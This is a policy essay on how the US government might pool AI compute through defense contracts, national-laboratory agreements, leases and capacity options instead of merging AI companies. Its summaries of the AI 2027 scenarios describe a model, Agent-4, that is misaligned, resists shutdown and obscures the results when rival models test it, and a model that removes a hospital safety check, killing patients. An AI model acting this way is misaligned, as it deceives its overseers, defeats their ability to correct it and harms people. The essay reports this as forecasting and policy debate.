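# Pooling AI compute without mergers: defense contracts, national laboratories and reserved capacity

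## What pooling compute means and which arrangements stop short of a merger

Pooling AI compute means using computing power from several owners for one purpose. Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A handful of large companies hold most of the compute in the United States. The frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, compete for access to it. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI.

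Some forecasts of very advanced AI assume that Washington will end this competition by merging the AI companies or by handing their compute to a single project. Looser arrangements, some already in place, leave the companies separate. The Defense Department pays several of them for research and prototypes, and the Energy Department partners them with its national laboratories. Other agreements, some still under negotiation, would reserve computing capacity for government use.

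### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, lists Nvidia's Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips*. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after a 2022 Nvidia chip that sold for about $34,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips by comparing how many low-precision operations each can perform per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because real performance varies with the job.

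AI laboratories use compute for training runs, research experiments and inference. A training run is the single long computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Its size is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. xAI's Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion FLOP, which would keep a 2024 iPad Pro busy for some 400,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In the research experiments that come before a training run, engineers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions or do work.

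*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs behind released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. The gap between final runs and experiments is probably narrower in operations performed than in spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the 2024 pattern still held, final training runs took roughly a twentieth of the company's compute that year.

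A government that wants to train one very large model needs a great many chips working on a single job. If it wants to run existing models for its analysts, or test hundreds of research ideas, it can pool smaller blocks of chips in different places, because those jobs do not depend on each other.

A large training run does need its chips linked. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told DatacenterDynamics that the biggest models do not fit on one chip, and that connecting the pieces becomes difficult once there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, so builders pack them close together. One standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy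 and Strategy, estimates that larger chip counts account for 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for about 33% and better chips for about 27%. A hundred thousand chips in one cluster are therefore more useful for a large training run than the same number scattered over fifty buildings, although engineers are working on training across several sites.

### Who owns American compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share of American-owned compute must be higher, because the world total includes chips that belong to Chinese and other foreign owners. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's supply, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers*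 (2025) placed about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, but cautioned that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since customers can rent it from anywhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. These are Epoch AI's middle estimates, and the ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reported that the five together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute. The rest goes to uses such as advertising and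 recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and ordinary cloud business.

A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would combine two companies that rent their chips, and the chips would still belong to the owners they rent from. Even those owners are not always free to act as they choose, because outside investors own part of some data centers and others serve as collateral for loans.

### Consolidation, partial pooling and four tests

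Consolidation brings several laboratories' compute, staff and models under one owner or authority. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), the Chinese government does this by merging the country's best researchers into one company's project and steering new chips to it.

Partial pooling combines some compute, models or staff for a shared purpose while the companies stay separate. For example, two AI companies might each lend a national laboratory a few thousand chips and a dozen engineers to build a model for fusion research. Each would keep training its own products on the rest of its chips, neither would see the other's weights, and both could leave when the project ended.

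There are many steps between these two cases. Four questions show how close a given arrangement comes to what a merged project could do.

1. Is there enough compute? The useful count is chips multiplied by time, often in GPU-months (one AI chip used for one month). A dollar figure is a poor substitute. A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend, which is not a promise to spend it, and the money may go on software and staff.
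2. Can it work together? For a single training run the chips need fast links and compatible software. For inference or separate experiments they mostly do not.
3. Can one authority direct it? Someone has to be able to decide which job runs next, and to stop a company's own work to make room. A right to buy services from a company is much weaker than that.
4. Are models and methods shared, under common security? Whoever holds a model's weights can run it, so each site that receives a copy becomes another place to steal it from. Rivals also have commercial reasons to keep their training methods to themselves.

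An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a company could lend the government a very large cluster but not share its best model.

### What each legal form binds the parties to do

The table gives the usual terms of six common kinds of agreement, though almost any of them can be stricter or looser.

| Form | What the parties must do | What they need not do |
|---|---|---|
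| Other transaction agreement | The company does the agreed research or builds the agreed prototype; the government pays on negotiated terms | Hand over chips, weights or staff, unless the text requires it |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nothing a court would enforce | Pay for, deliver or reserve anything |
| Cooperative research agreement with a national laboratory | Each side supplies the people, equipment or money it promised for a joint project | Give up title to its own inventions |
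| Supercomputer user agreement | The laboratory gives an outside user time on its machine; the user follows the facility's terms | Open the user's own compute to the government |
| Capacity lease | The provider makes chips available for a set period; the customer pays | Share models, methods or engineers |
| Option to call on capacity | The provider delivers chips if the holder asks; the holder pays for the right to ask | Use the capacity at all (the holder's choice) |

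The Defense Department can use a flexible contract called an other transaction agreement. These agreements generally fall outside the laws and regulations that govern ordinary federal contracts, according to ExecutiveGov, which cited the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal spending for Congress. The two sides can therefore write terms to suit the project. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that defense officials said this flexibility helps during prototype development but comes with less oversight of contractors' costs. The agreements can also attract firms that have never worked with the department. In fiscal 2024 the department committed more than $16 billion to prototypes through these agreements and $2 billion to production, according to GAO. For ten of the 18 weapon systems GAO examined, the department planned to switch to standard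 contracts for production.

Existing statutes also limit these agreements to research and development or to prototypes, according to *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) by MITRE, a non-profit that advises federal agencies. MITRE presents wider authority from Congress as one way to support the push by the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to buy more commercial products. Testing a laboratory's model on military planning fits easily within current law, but a standing supply of chips looks more like an ordinary purchase and might need another kind of contract.

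A memorandum of understanding is easier to sign because it commits the parties to little. It records what they hope to do together and normally leaves money, delivery dates and penalties to later agreements. It can still be useful because it names the people who will talk and states what each side wants. But a press release about a memorandum is not evidence that anyone has delivered chips.

The Energy Department's national laboratories, which also take part in its Genesis Mission to apply AI to science, have a firmer form of partnership called the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under a CRADA, a company and a laboratory both contribute to a joint project. Sandia National Laboratories' *Opportunity to collaborate using a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* lists a detailed statement of work, a defined source of funds and the Energy Department's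 approval as requirements before work begins. The company may contribute cash or make an in-kind contribution, such as staff time or equipment. An AI company might contribute credits for computing time.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the laboratory may not fund its partners, according to Ames Laboratory's older guide, *Cooperative Research & Development Agreements (CRADA)*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory told prospective partners in *Biological and Environmental Sciences Directorate* that the Energy Department typically covers the laboratory's own costs if funds are available. A company therefore contributes cash or in-kind resources to take part, and in return gets access to the laboratory's scientists and machines.

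These agreements also identify what each side already owned. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *LBNL Model CRADA* (2018), the parties list their "background intellectual property", meaning work that existed before the agreement or that they first produced outside it. A model that a company trained before signing seems to fit that description. According to the guide *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, each party keeps title to its own inventions when the project ends. Two rival laboratories could sign separate agreements with the same national laboratory without learning anything about each other's methods.

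A user agreement lets outsiders work on government machines, such as those at NERSC, the Energy Department's supercomputer center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Pooling plans usually involve moving compute the other way, from companies to the government. The user does most of the work, and users who want to keep their results private pay a fee. Such an agreement can give a company's researchers time on federal hardware, but it gives the government no claim on the company's data centers.

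Leases move compute on a much larger scale, and companies already sign them with direct rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 alone provides 3.6 million H100-equivalent GPU-months a year. This is a limited kind of pooling that doesn't require a merger. Anthropic gets the use of the chips, and the two companies keep building competing models.

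The holder of an option pays for the right to demand capacity later, on terms fixed now, and may never use that right. Reserved capacity costs more because the provider must keep the chips available to one customer throughout. An option appeals to a government because it need not pay for idle hardware in quiet years. But the government would probably call on the chips in a crisis, when the provider's other customers want them too. The market was tight even without a crisis in 2026, when the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30%. Unless the contract specifies whose work stops, the provider will have to break its promises to either the government or its other customers.

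## The view that only a single project can pool capability

Some people who study advanced AI doubt that contracts and leases between separate companies will be enough. They expect AI to matter so much to national security that one organisation will have to hold most of the compute, the best researchers and the best model. Some only predict that the US government will set up such a project, while others have asked Congress to fund one.

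### A merger by emergency powers

The most detailed account of how a merger might happen is in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors meant it as a forecast and say they do not endorse many of the choices in it. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose American rivals start three to nine months behind.

The government first becomes involved in late 2026, when the Defense Department hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland specify an other transaction agreement with a "DX" rating, the highest priority the department can give an order. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model that hacks nearly as well as the best humans and can run as thousands of copies at once. Someone suggests nationalising the company. The president's advisers, who come from the tech industry, answer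 that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president adds security requirements to the contract instead, but China still steals the model.

In the scenario, AIs do most of OpenBrain's research by August 2027, and the White House draws up a plan in case the American lead shrinks. The government would use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against 10% for DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, the government does combine the leading American projects under OpenBrain.

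The transfer would not add any chips, and American companies would still hold 70% of the world's compute. OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent would grow from 2:1 to 5:1, while the other American companies' share would fall from 50% to 20%.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that OpenAI had access to roughly 8% or 9% of the world's compute, and that the five biggest frontier laboratories together had about 30%. Even a merger of all five would have fallen well short of OpenBrain's 50%. To reach that share, the government would also have had to take capacity that the cloud companies were using for other customers or for their own products.

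It isn't clear that the law would allow this. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities, but Congress let the Act's separate power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A president might be able to make cloud companies serve one project first, but handing one company's buildings to another looks much harder to defend in court. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that it would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might win them over by bringing them into the project. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026, though that dispute was about how the military could use the company's models.

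### Aschenbrenner's project and the commission's

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar prediction in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He pictured a few hundred top researchers moving to a secure location while industry and government built a trillion-dollar cluster at record speed.

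He had a looser legal arrangement in mind than that picture suggests, and compared it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He thought the laboratories and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government and agree to merge more or less voluntarily. His deadline has not passed yet.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb under army command. The commission's version would have given leading AI, cloud and data center companies large multiyear contracts and put a DX rating on the supplies they needed. It was a plan for partial pooling with a very large budget, and it did not ask Congress to merge companies. The commission's next annual report proposed a similar national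 goal for quantum computing, with a target date of 2030.

### What the forecasters now expect

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the 2027 scenario. The group has moved its dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a December update, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Kokotajlo's own median date for AGI moved from 2028 to about 2030, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier, and that November it titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AIs do the research that makes better AIs, and progress speeds up sharply.

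The group's recommendations matter more to the question of mergers than its dates do. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for governments published in July 2026, describes the United States and China acting together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a verified slowdown in which "multiple companies across multiple countries" advance slowly instead of racing in secret. This is nearly the opposite of moving half the world's compute into one company. The plan doesn't retract the earlier forecast, because the team had already said in 2025 that its recommendations would be quite different from the story, but it does mean that the group behind the best-known merger scenario does not want the merger.

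### The argument, step by step

The case for one project starts with returns to scale. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that many competing AI systems were more likely than consolidation, Kokotajlo replied, "I think there are pretty strong returns to scale in AI," and added that "winner-take-all dynamics" would intensify once the intelligence explosion began. Bigger training runs produce better models, which speed up the research behind the next one. Chips still limit the pace. In the project's scenario for September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model that thinks at about 50 times human speed and is better at AI research than any person. Its algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than they would without AI help, because there isn't enough compute to test all the ideas. DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of chips.

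This is a good argument for concentrating large amounts of compute, but a company can do that by buying or renting it. Kokotajlo himself concludes only that small outfits are likely to struggle against giant data centers, so his team's war games usually have one leading company and a handful of others close behind. An industry with four very large laboratories fits the argument about as well as an industry with one.

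A single project would also avoid running the same experiment several times. Suppose five laboratories each use a thousand GPUs for a month to find out that the same training trick fails. A merged project would run the experiment once and have four thousand GPU-months left for other ideas. The saving could be large because so much research compute goes to experiments. Some of the repetition is useful, since it catches mistakes, and no outsider knows how much repetition there is. Separate laboratories could also save the compute by telling each other their results, but rivals have little reason to do that unless someone makes them. Kokotajlo told Axios that he now wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights". He wants outsiders to be able to check the companies' safety work, but the same rule would let each laboratory skip experiments that another had already run.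 Laboratories could share results this way without a common owner, though they would need a rule or contract that rivals will honour.

Aschenbrenner cared most about the United States having a lead it could use for safety. With a two-year lead over China, it could give up some months to make sure a powerful system was under control, but with a two-month lead it would feel that it had to keep going. In the 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument against pausing is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

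Domestic rivals make this worse. A company that stops for three months can lose its place to another US company, even if China is a year behind. A merger removes that domestic pressure, and so does a rule that stops every company at the same time. The simplest proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by, for example, making companies use all their compute for inference. That requires legal authority over all the laboratories, but they could stay separate. Neither a merger nor a domestic pause would slow China. More compute would help the leader stay ahead of China, provided the new chips did not bring delays of their own.

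The case for one secured site is partly about theft, since every extra copy of a model's weights needs guarding. In the AI 2027 scenario, China concentrates 40% of its AI compute at one site, cuts the outside connections and keeps its teams apart, and American cyberattacks fail to do serious damage there. OpenBrain's compute is harder to defend because its "cluster" is a network of campuses across the country, joined by billions of dollars' worth of fibre. The company cannot cut those links because sites that train together have to exchange weights quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that eavesdroppers might tap the cables and junctions.

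Even the story's single project is spread over more than one site. Putting the most sensitive work in one place mostly takes construction and guards, and a company could do it without merging. A merger would leave fewer organisations to steal from, but more people would know the best methods. In the story, OpenBrain limits full knowledge of one model to 200 researchers and 50 government officials, and that group still includes several spies. Strictly separating teams would help, but it would prevent some of the sharing that was supposed to justify the merger.

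The need for a single chain of command comes closest to requiring a merger. In an emergency the government may want to stop ten thousand separate jobs and give every chip to one, and independent companies with their own customers and lenders will resist. But the government can gain control over the leading company alone by contract. In the AI 2027 scenario, after a whistleblower reveals the problems with Agent-4, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an "Oversight Committee" of officials and company managers. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The committee can decide how OpenBrain uses its compute, but it has no control over the trailing companies' chips. Only the Defense Production Act plan would cover those.

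In the scenario, pooling takes China most of a year, even though its government has far more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy with jobs already under way. By the end of 2026 they share weights and divide the work, with one campus training a new model, another producing synthetic data and a third running experiments. Nearly half the country's AI compute takes part. Most of the rest runs recommendation systems and other commercial services, or sits in small clusters too scattered to help.

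### When rivals stay a month apart

In the original scenario, OpenBrain's comfortable lead makes it an obvious place to send everyone else's chips. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, trail OpenBrain by only one month. The new scenario keeps the original dates, but Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down.

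The three companies need revenue to keep up with each other, so they release powerful models earlier. A NeuroMorph model removes a rarely used safety check from hospital software, and four intensive-care patients die. The deaths and rising unemployment prepare the public for the news that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. The White House orders that OpenBrain's model and Elaris's Elara-3 test each other, with the Energy Department in charge. No single project could arrange this kind of partial pooling, because it requires two strong models from different developers. Agent-4 obscures the results, but the president orders it shut down.

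The companies still consolidate. NeuroMorph joins Elaris by choice, and its shareholders get 40% of the combined company. When China pulls ahead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of the compute of OpenBrain, the original leader, to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy. A fifth of the compute goes to making AI safe.

The author therefore doesn't expect a close race to keep the laboratories separate. Pressure from China still leads to a merger, but the race lets Washington choose which laboratory to build it around. If officials had carried out the first scenario's contingency plan in August 2027, they would have given OpenBrain half the world's compute about a month before it produced Agent-4.

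Readers can't credit competition alone for the story's better outcome, because the story changes two main assumptions at once. The story ends better partly because Elaris succeeds at alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), and its author admits to being more optimistic about that than the rest of the team. Having more companies makes it more likely that someone builds a safe model, but also that someone builds a dangerous one. Kokotajlo liked the scenario but thought its series of crises and treaties was a bit too fast and too optimistic.

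### Objections to having one project at all

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined whether centralising would be desirable even if it were possible. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that this is "very unclear", but its best guess is that centralising would probably be harmful on balance because of the risk of concentrated power. Forethought also disputes the claim that centralisation is inevitable, which supporters sometimes use to avoid asking whether it is desirable. It recommends improving the odds of a good outcome under either arrangement, so that governments don't have to bet on one project being well run.

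The 2027 scenario illustrates the worry about power. In its hopeful ending, superintelligence answers to a committee of company leaders and government officials, which gives them power over the future of humanity. The committee mostly behaves well, but nothing in the arrangement guarantees that it will.

Supporters can answer that power is concentrating anyway. Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that it was concentrating in the people who run the top three AI companies, and a government project would at least answer to elected officials. Lifland told AXRP that, if AIs are aligned, who controls them and sets their rules matters more than how many there are. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes protecting such a project against weight theft and internal power grabs, including through board-approved limits on the authority of automated research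 systems. These checks depend on the project's leaders obeying them. Independent companies limit each other even if their leaders behave badly, though three companies are not many and could all give in to the same government.

A national project might also provoke the race it was meant to win, as Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from early 2025. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally. Katzke and Futerman point out that if both are true, China could not safely let the United States finish first and would have good reason to sabotage or attack the project. They add that a race raises the risk of losing control of the AI and of weakening democracy at home. They propose cooperation instead, because they think each country would rather stop than race if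 it were confident that the other had stopped.

The 2027 scenario contains some of this danger. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centers, and Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan. Supporters of a single project reply that China will race whatever Washington does. In the scenario, China begins pooling its companies' work a year before the United States considers doing the same. The supporters' argument is weaker if the two governments can check each other's compliance with an agreement, but nobody has yet shown that they can do this for AI on a large scale.

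Leaving many capable companies in place also makes cooperation harder. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes the 2040 plan because compute would build up during a long slowdown, along with software techniques that the rules forbid anyone to use. A company or country that broke the agreement could use those techniques almost at once and might reach superintelligence within a week. The more projects have enough compute to try this, the more likely one of them is to do it. A single national project would leave inspectors with fewer places to watch. This is probably the best argument for consolidation that does not depend on beating China, although it supports a small number of closely watched projects equally well.

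The last objection is that a single project can fail all at once. If its leaders back the wrong method, nobody else has the chips to try a better one. There would also be no rival model of similar ability to test a misaligned one. A single project could partly protect itself by running separate teams, as the Manhattan Project did when it developed both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb in case one design failed. But the teams would still share a chain of command and a security service, and under pressure the project's leaders could close the slower team and give its chips to the faster one.

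## The view that contracts can give the government what it needs

An intelligence agency that wants an AI model to sort intercepted messages can buy access to one, and switch to another if it falls behind, without owning a data center. People who think contracts are enough tend to start from cases like this, but they disagree about how much control the government needs beyond access. Pentagon buyers mostly want good models from several companies. Some analysts expect officials to gain most of an owner's powers by adding contracts, security rules and oversight one at a time. A few academics and officials want shared machines that the government owns, leases or hosts on its land.

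### Buying the best model of the month

Until early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon allowed in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later said he was alarmed to realise that Claude might fail, or refuse a request, in the middle of a war with nothing to replace it. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military use, and began moving its classified work to other suppliers.

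By September, Michael was arguing that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the single supplier might have stopped keeping up with the best models, and that the leader changes every month or even every week. His "number one idea" was therefore to have several models.

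Michael was talking about procurement, but the argument also applies to mergers. An agency with contracts for four models can drop the weakest when its contract ends, which a government that relied on one developer could not do.

Having several suppliers also suits a military with many different jobs. Rand Waldron, a vice president in Oracle's cloud business, doubted that one model would be best at all of writing code, analysing data, managing supplies and choosing targets, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). He said defense officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four companies. Oracle sells cloud services to the government, so it has an interest in this. Michael told reporters that troops using Maven, a military data system from Palantir, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster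 than both. His department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so his account is weak evidence about which model is better.

Competition gives the buyer some bargaining power too. Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Michael said he wanted all four of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and that each had to let the military use its model for any lawful purpose. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that an official acknowledged the fight with Anthropic had helped to set the tone for talks with the other three, and that one of them had already accepted the condition at every level of classification. A merged private laboratory would not face this pressure, though the government would not need to bargain with a laboratory it owned.

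Energy Secretary Chris Wright makes a similar case about hardware. In 2025 he said private data center companies are "where the capital is" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). In May 2026 he described partnerships under the Genesis Mission as business deals that let both sides skip "a long process", and said the government would not design or build the biggest new machines (GovCIO Media, *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*, 2026). A company with millions of customers can spread the cost of a cluster across them, while a government project would have to pay for all of it, including the months when it had little to run.

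After the government buys access to a model, it still has to connect the model to its own systems and have secure chips to run it on. Michael admitted that he couldn't simply turn on another model when the trouble with Anthropic began, because classified systems take so much effort to connect to. An official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not reach the official's inbox or build agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, reports in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that shortages of classified compute delay or end AI projects.

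The usual objection to Michael's plan is that switching models is slow. If the leader changes every month and a move takes half a year, the military will always be using an outdated model. Staff have to remove the old model piece by piece, and its replacement must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. About six months after the White House told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Michael said the move was roughly 90% complete.

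Defenders of this view reply that the department had to approve the alternatives from scratch because it had only ever approved one model. With several already connected, an analyst could change models without waiting for a new review. The Pentagon said in May that it was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. The reply is plausible, and Michael says the Maven work moved months before the rest. But each new version of a model may need its own approval, so the military could still lag behind ordinary customers.

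Buyers have more trouble getting models that companies won't sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have used unreleased systems to solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics, according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article on the conservative news site Townhall. The Pentagon also cut itself off from Anthropic, a leading supplier. In May, while it was moving away from the company, it was interested in Anthropic's Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding software weaknesses. A customer can offer more money or accept the seller's terms, but the government needs powers beyond a customer's to insist on access.

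### Gaining control by degrees

In *Soft Nationalization*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Deric Cheng (2024) argued that the government would gain those powers gradually. He wrote it nearly three months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project. Cheng thought a new Manhattan Project was the wrong comparison because frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it, and the biggest laboratories were tied into the rest of their parent companies' business. He also thought a takeover would remove the competition that had helped put the United States ahead. He expected officials to meet their security goals with lighter measures and to take full ownership only as a last resort. The essay is a forecast and does not recommend any of these measures.

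One paper lists thirteen groups of possible government measures, each running from mild to severe. On compute, the government could begin by making companies report large clusters. It could then cap how much compute one project may use, require permits for advanced chips, or set up a body that approves every major allocation. The most severe option is for the government to own the clusters. The group for government projects begins with one-off contracts and ends with a federal agency that absorbs the laboratories' key teams.

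The most severe form of soft nationalization is effectively a merger. The step just before it matters most for pooling, because a body that approves every large allocation of compute could put one job ahead of all others while the chips stayed with their owners. That body would have most of the power over the chips that the head of a merged project would have.

Cheng's own example shows what ordinary contracts might fail to deliver. In an imagined 2029, American intelligence learns that China has built swarms of AI-controlled drones. The United States is behind because it paid laboratories for exploratory research and did not oversee the work directly. The government then requires the laboratories to put substantial resources into military AI, places officials on their boards and requires permits for advanced chips. The laboratories remain private, but the government acts only after China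 has pulled ahead.

The Cairo Review's 2026 article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that "soft nationalization is already underway". It expects the government to first seek visibility through reporting and testing, and then to demand a say over some training runs and releases. The next step would be "operational integration", which includes classified development, priority access to chips and power, and government decisions about who gets capacity. The article sees a formal takeover as a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs.

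The evidence so far is mostly about the government's ability to see what AI companies are doing. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report safety tests and large computing clusters. A June 2026 order from President Trump rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day process for the government to see new models before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over a reported way around its safeguards, which comes closer to control over releases. None of these steps let officials decide how a company uses its chips.

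The government could also gain influence by holding shares in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump spoke in June 2026 of making the public "a partnership in this revolution". The government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake in an AI company would give the public a share of the profits, but it would not normally let the government choose the next training run.

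Townhall addresses compute directly by proposing a second voluntary accord to follow the one that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Each developer would promise to spend at least 75% of its compute on serving customers, and the outside evaluators promised under the first accord would check compliance. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and gave roughly half to research. If all research counted against the remaining 25%, it would have had to cut research compute from about 850,000 H100-equivalents to 425,000. That is a large cut to expect from a promise no court could enforce. The freed chips would also go to whichever customers paid for them, so the government would be one bidder among many.

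The Cairo Review article acknowledges weaknesses in control by degrees. During the Fable 5 dispute, cloud companies, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised a decision, and it is still unclear who had the authority to make it. Unpredictable intervention may also push foreign customers towards freely available Chinese models. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes the move towards government control altogether. He argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. His objection would still apply if the companies remained private on paper but officials made the main decisions.

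Supporters of a single project criticize this view from the opposite direction. One reader of Cheng's essay objected that its reasons for ruling out a takeover treat AI as a normal technology. If officials came to believe that superintelligence was close and dangerous, the reader argued, they would find a way past the legal and financial obstacles. The reply was that the government can have control without ownership, because Washington probably cares most about hacking, weapons and what reaches China, and can control those without running chatbots for the public. Another suggestion in the discussion was that officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers, and would try lighter measures in the meantime.

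That answer is convincing about how the process starts, but it covers much less of how the process ends, and it depends on officials having those years. Also, most of the lighter measures let the government watch or stop something, while fewer let it make several companies act together.

### Machines that the government owns or shares

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal (2024) propose publicly funded, owned and operated data centers and cloud services alongside private ones. Federal staff would organise public data and train models for security agencies and other public uses. Sitaraman and Pascal also want rules for private AI companies like those for public utilities. They claim that a public system would give the government an independent option if a contractor withheld its services, and would push private suppliers to offer better prices.

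According to a summary by the Economic Security Project, Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which published that paper, argues that the Defense Production Act already lets the government acquire chips for a public cloud. His use of the law looks easier to defend than the one in *AI 2027* because the government would be acquiring equipment for itself. Congress would still have to provide the money.

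The US National Science Foundation runs a small shared computing program for researchers, the National AI Research Resource. Its pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, with help from over 25 companies and nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. Sitaraman and Pascal consider it too small, and not truly public because it depends on private providers.

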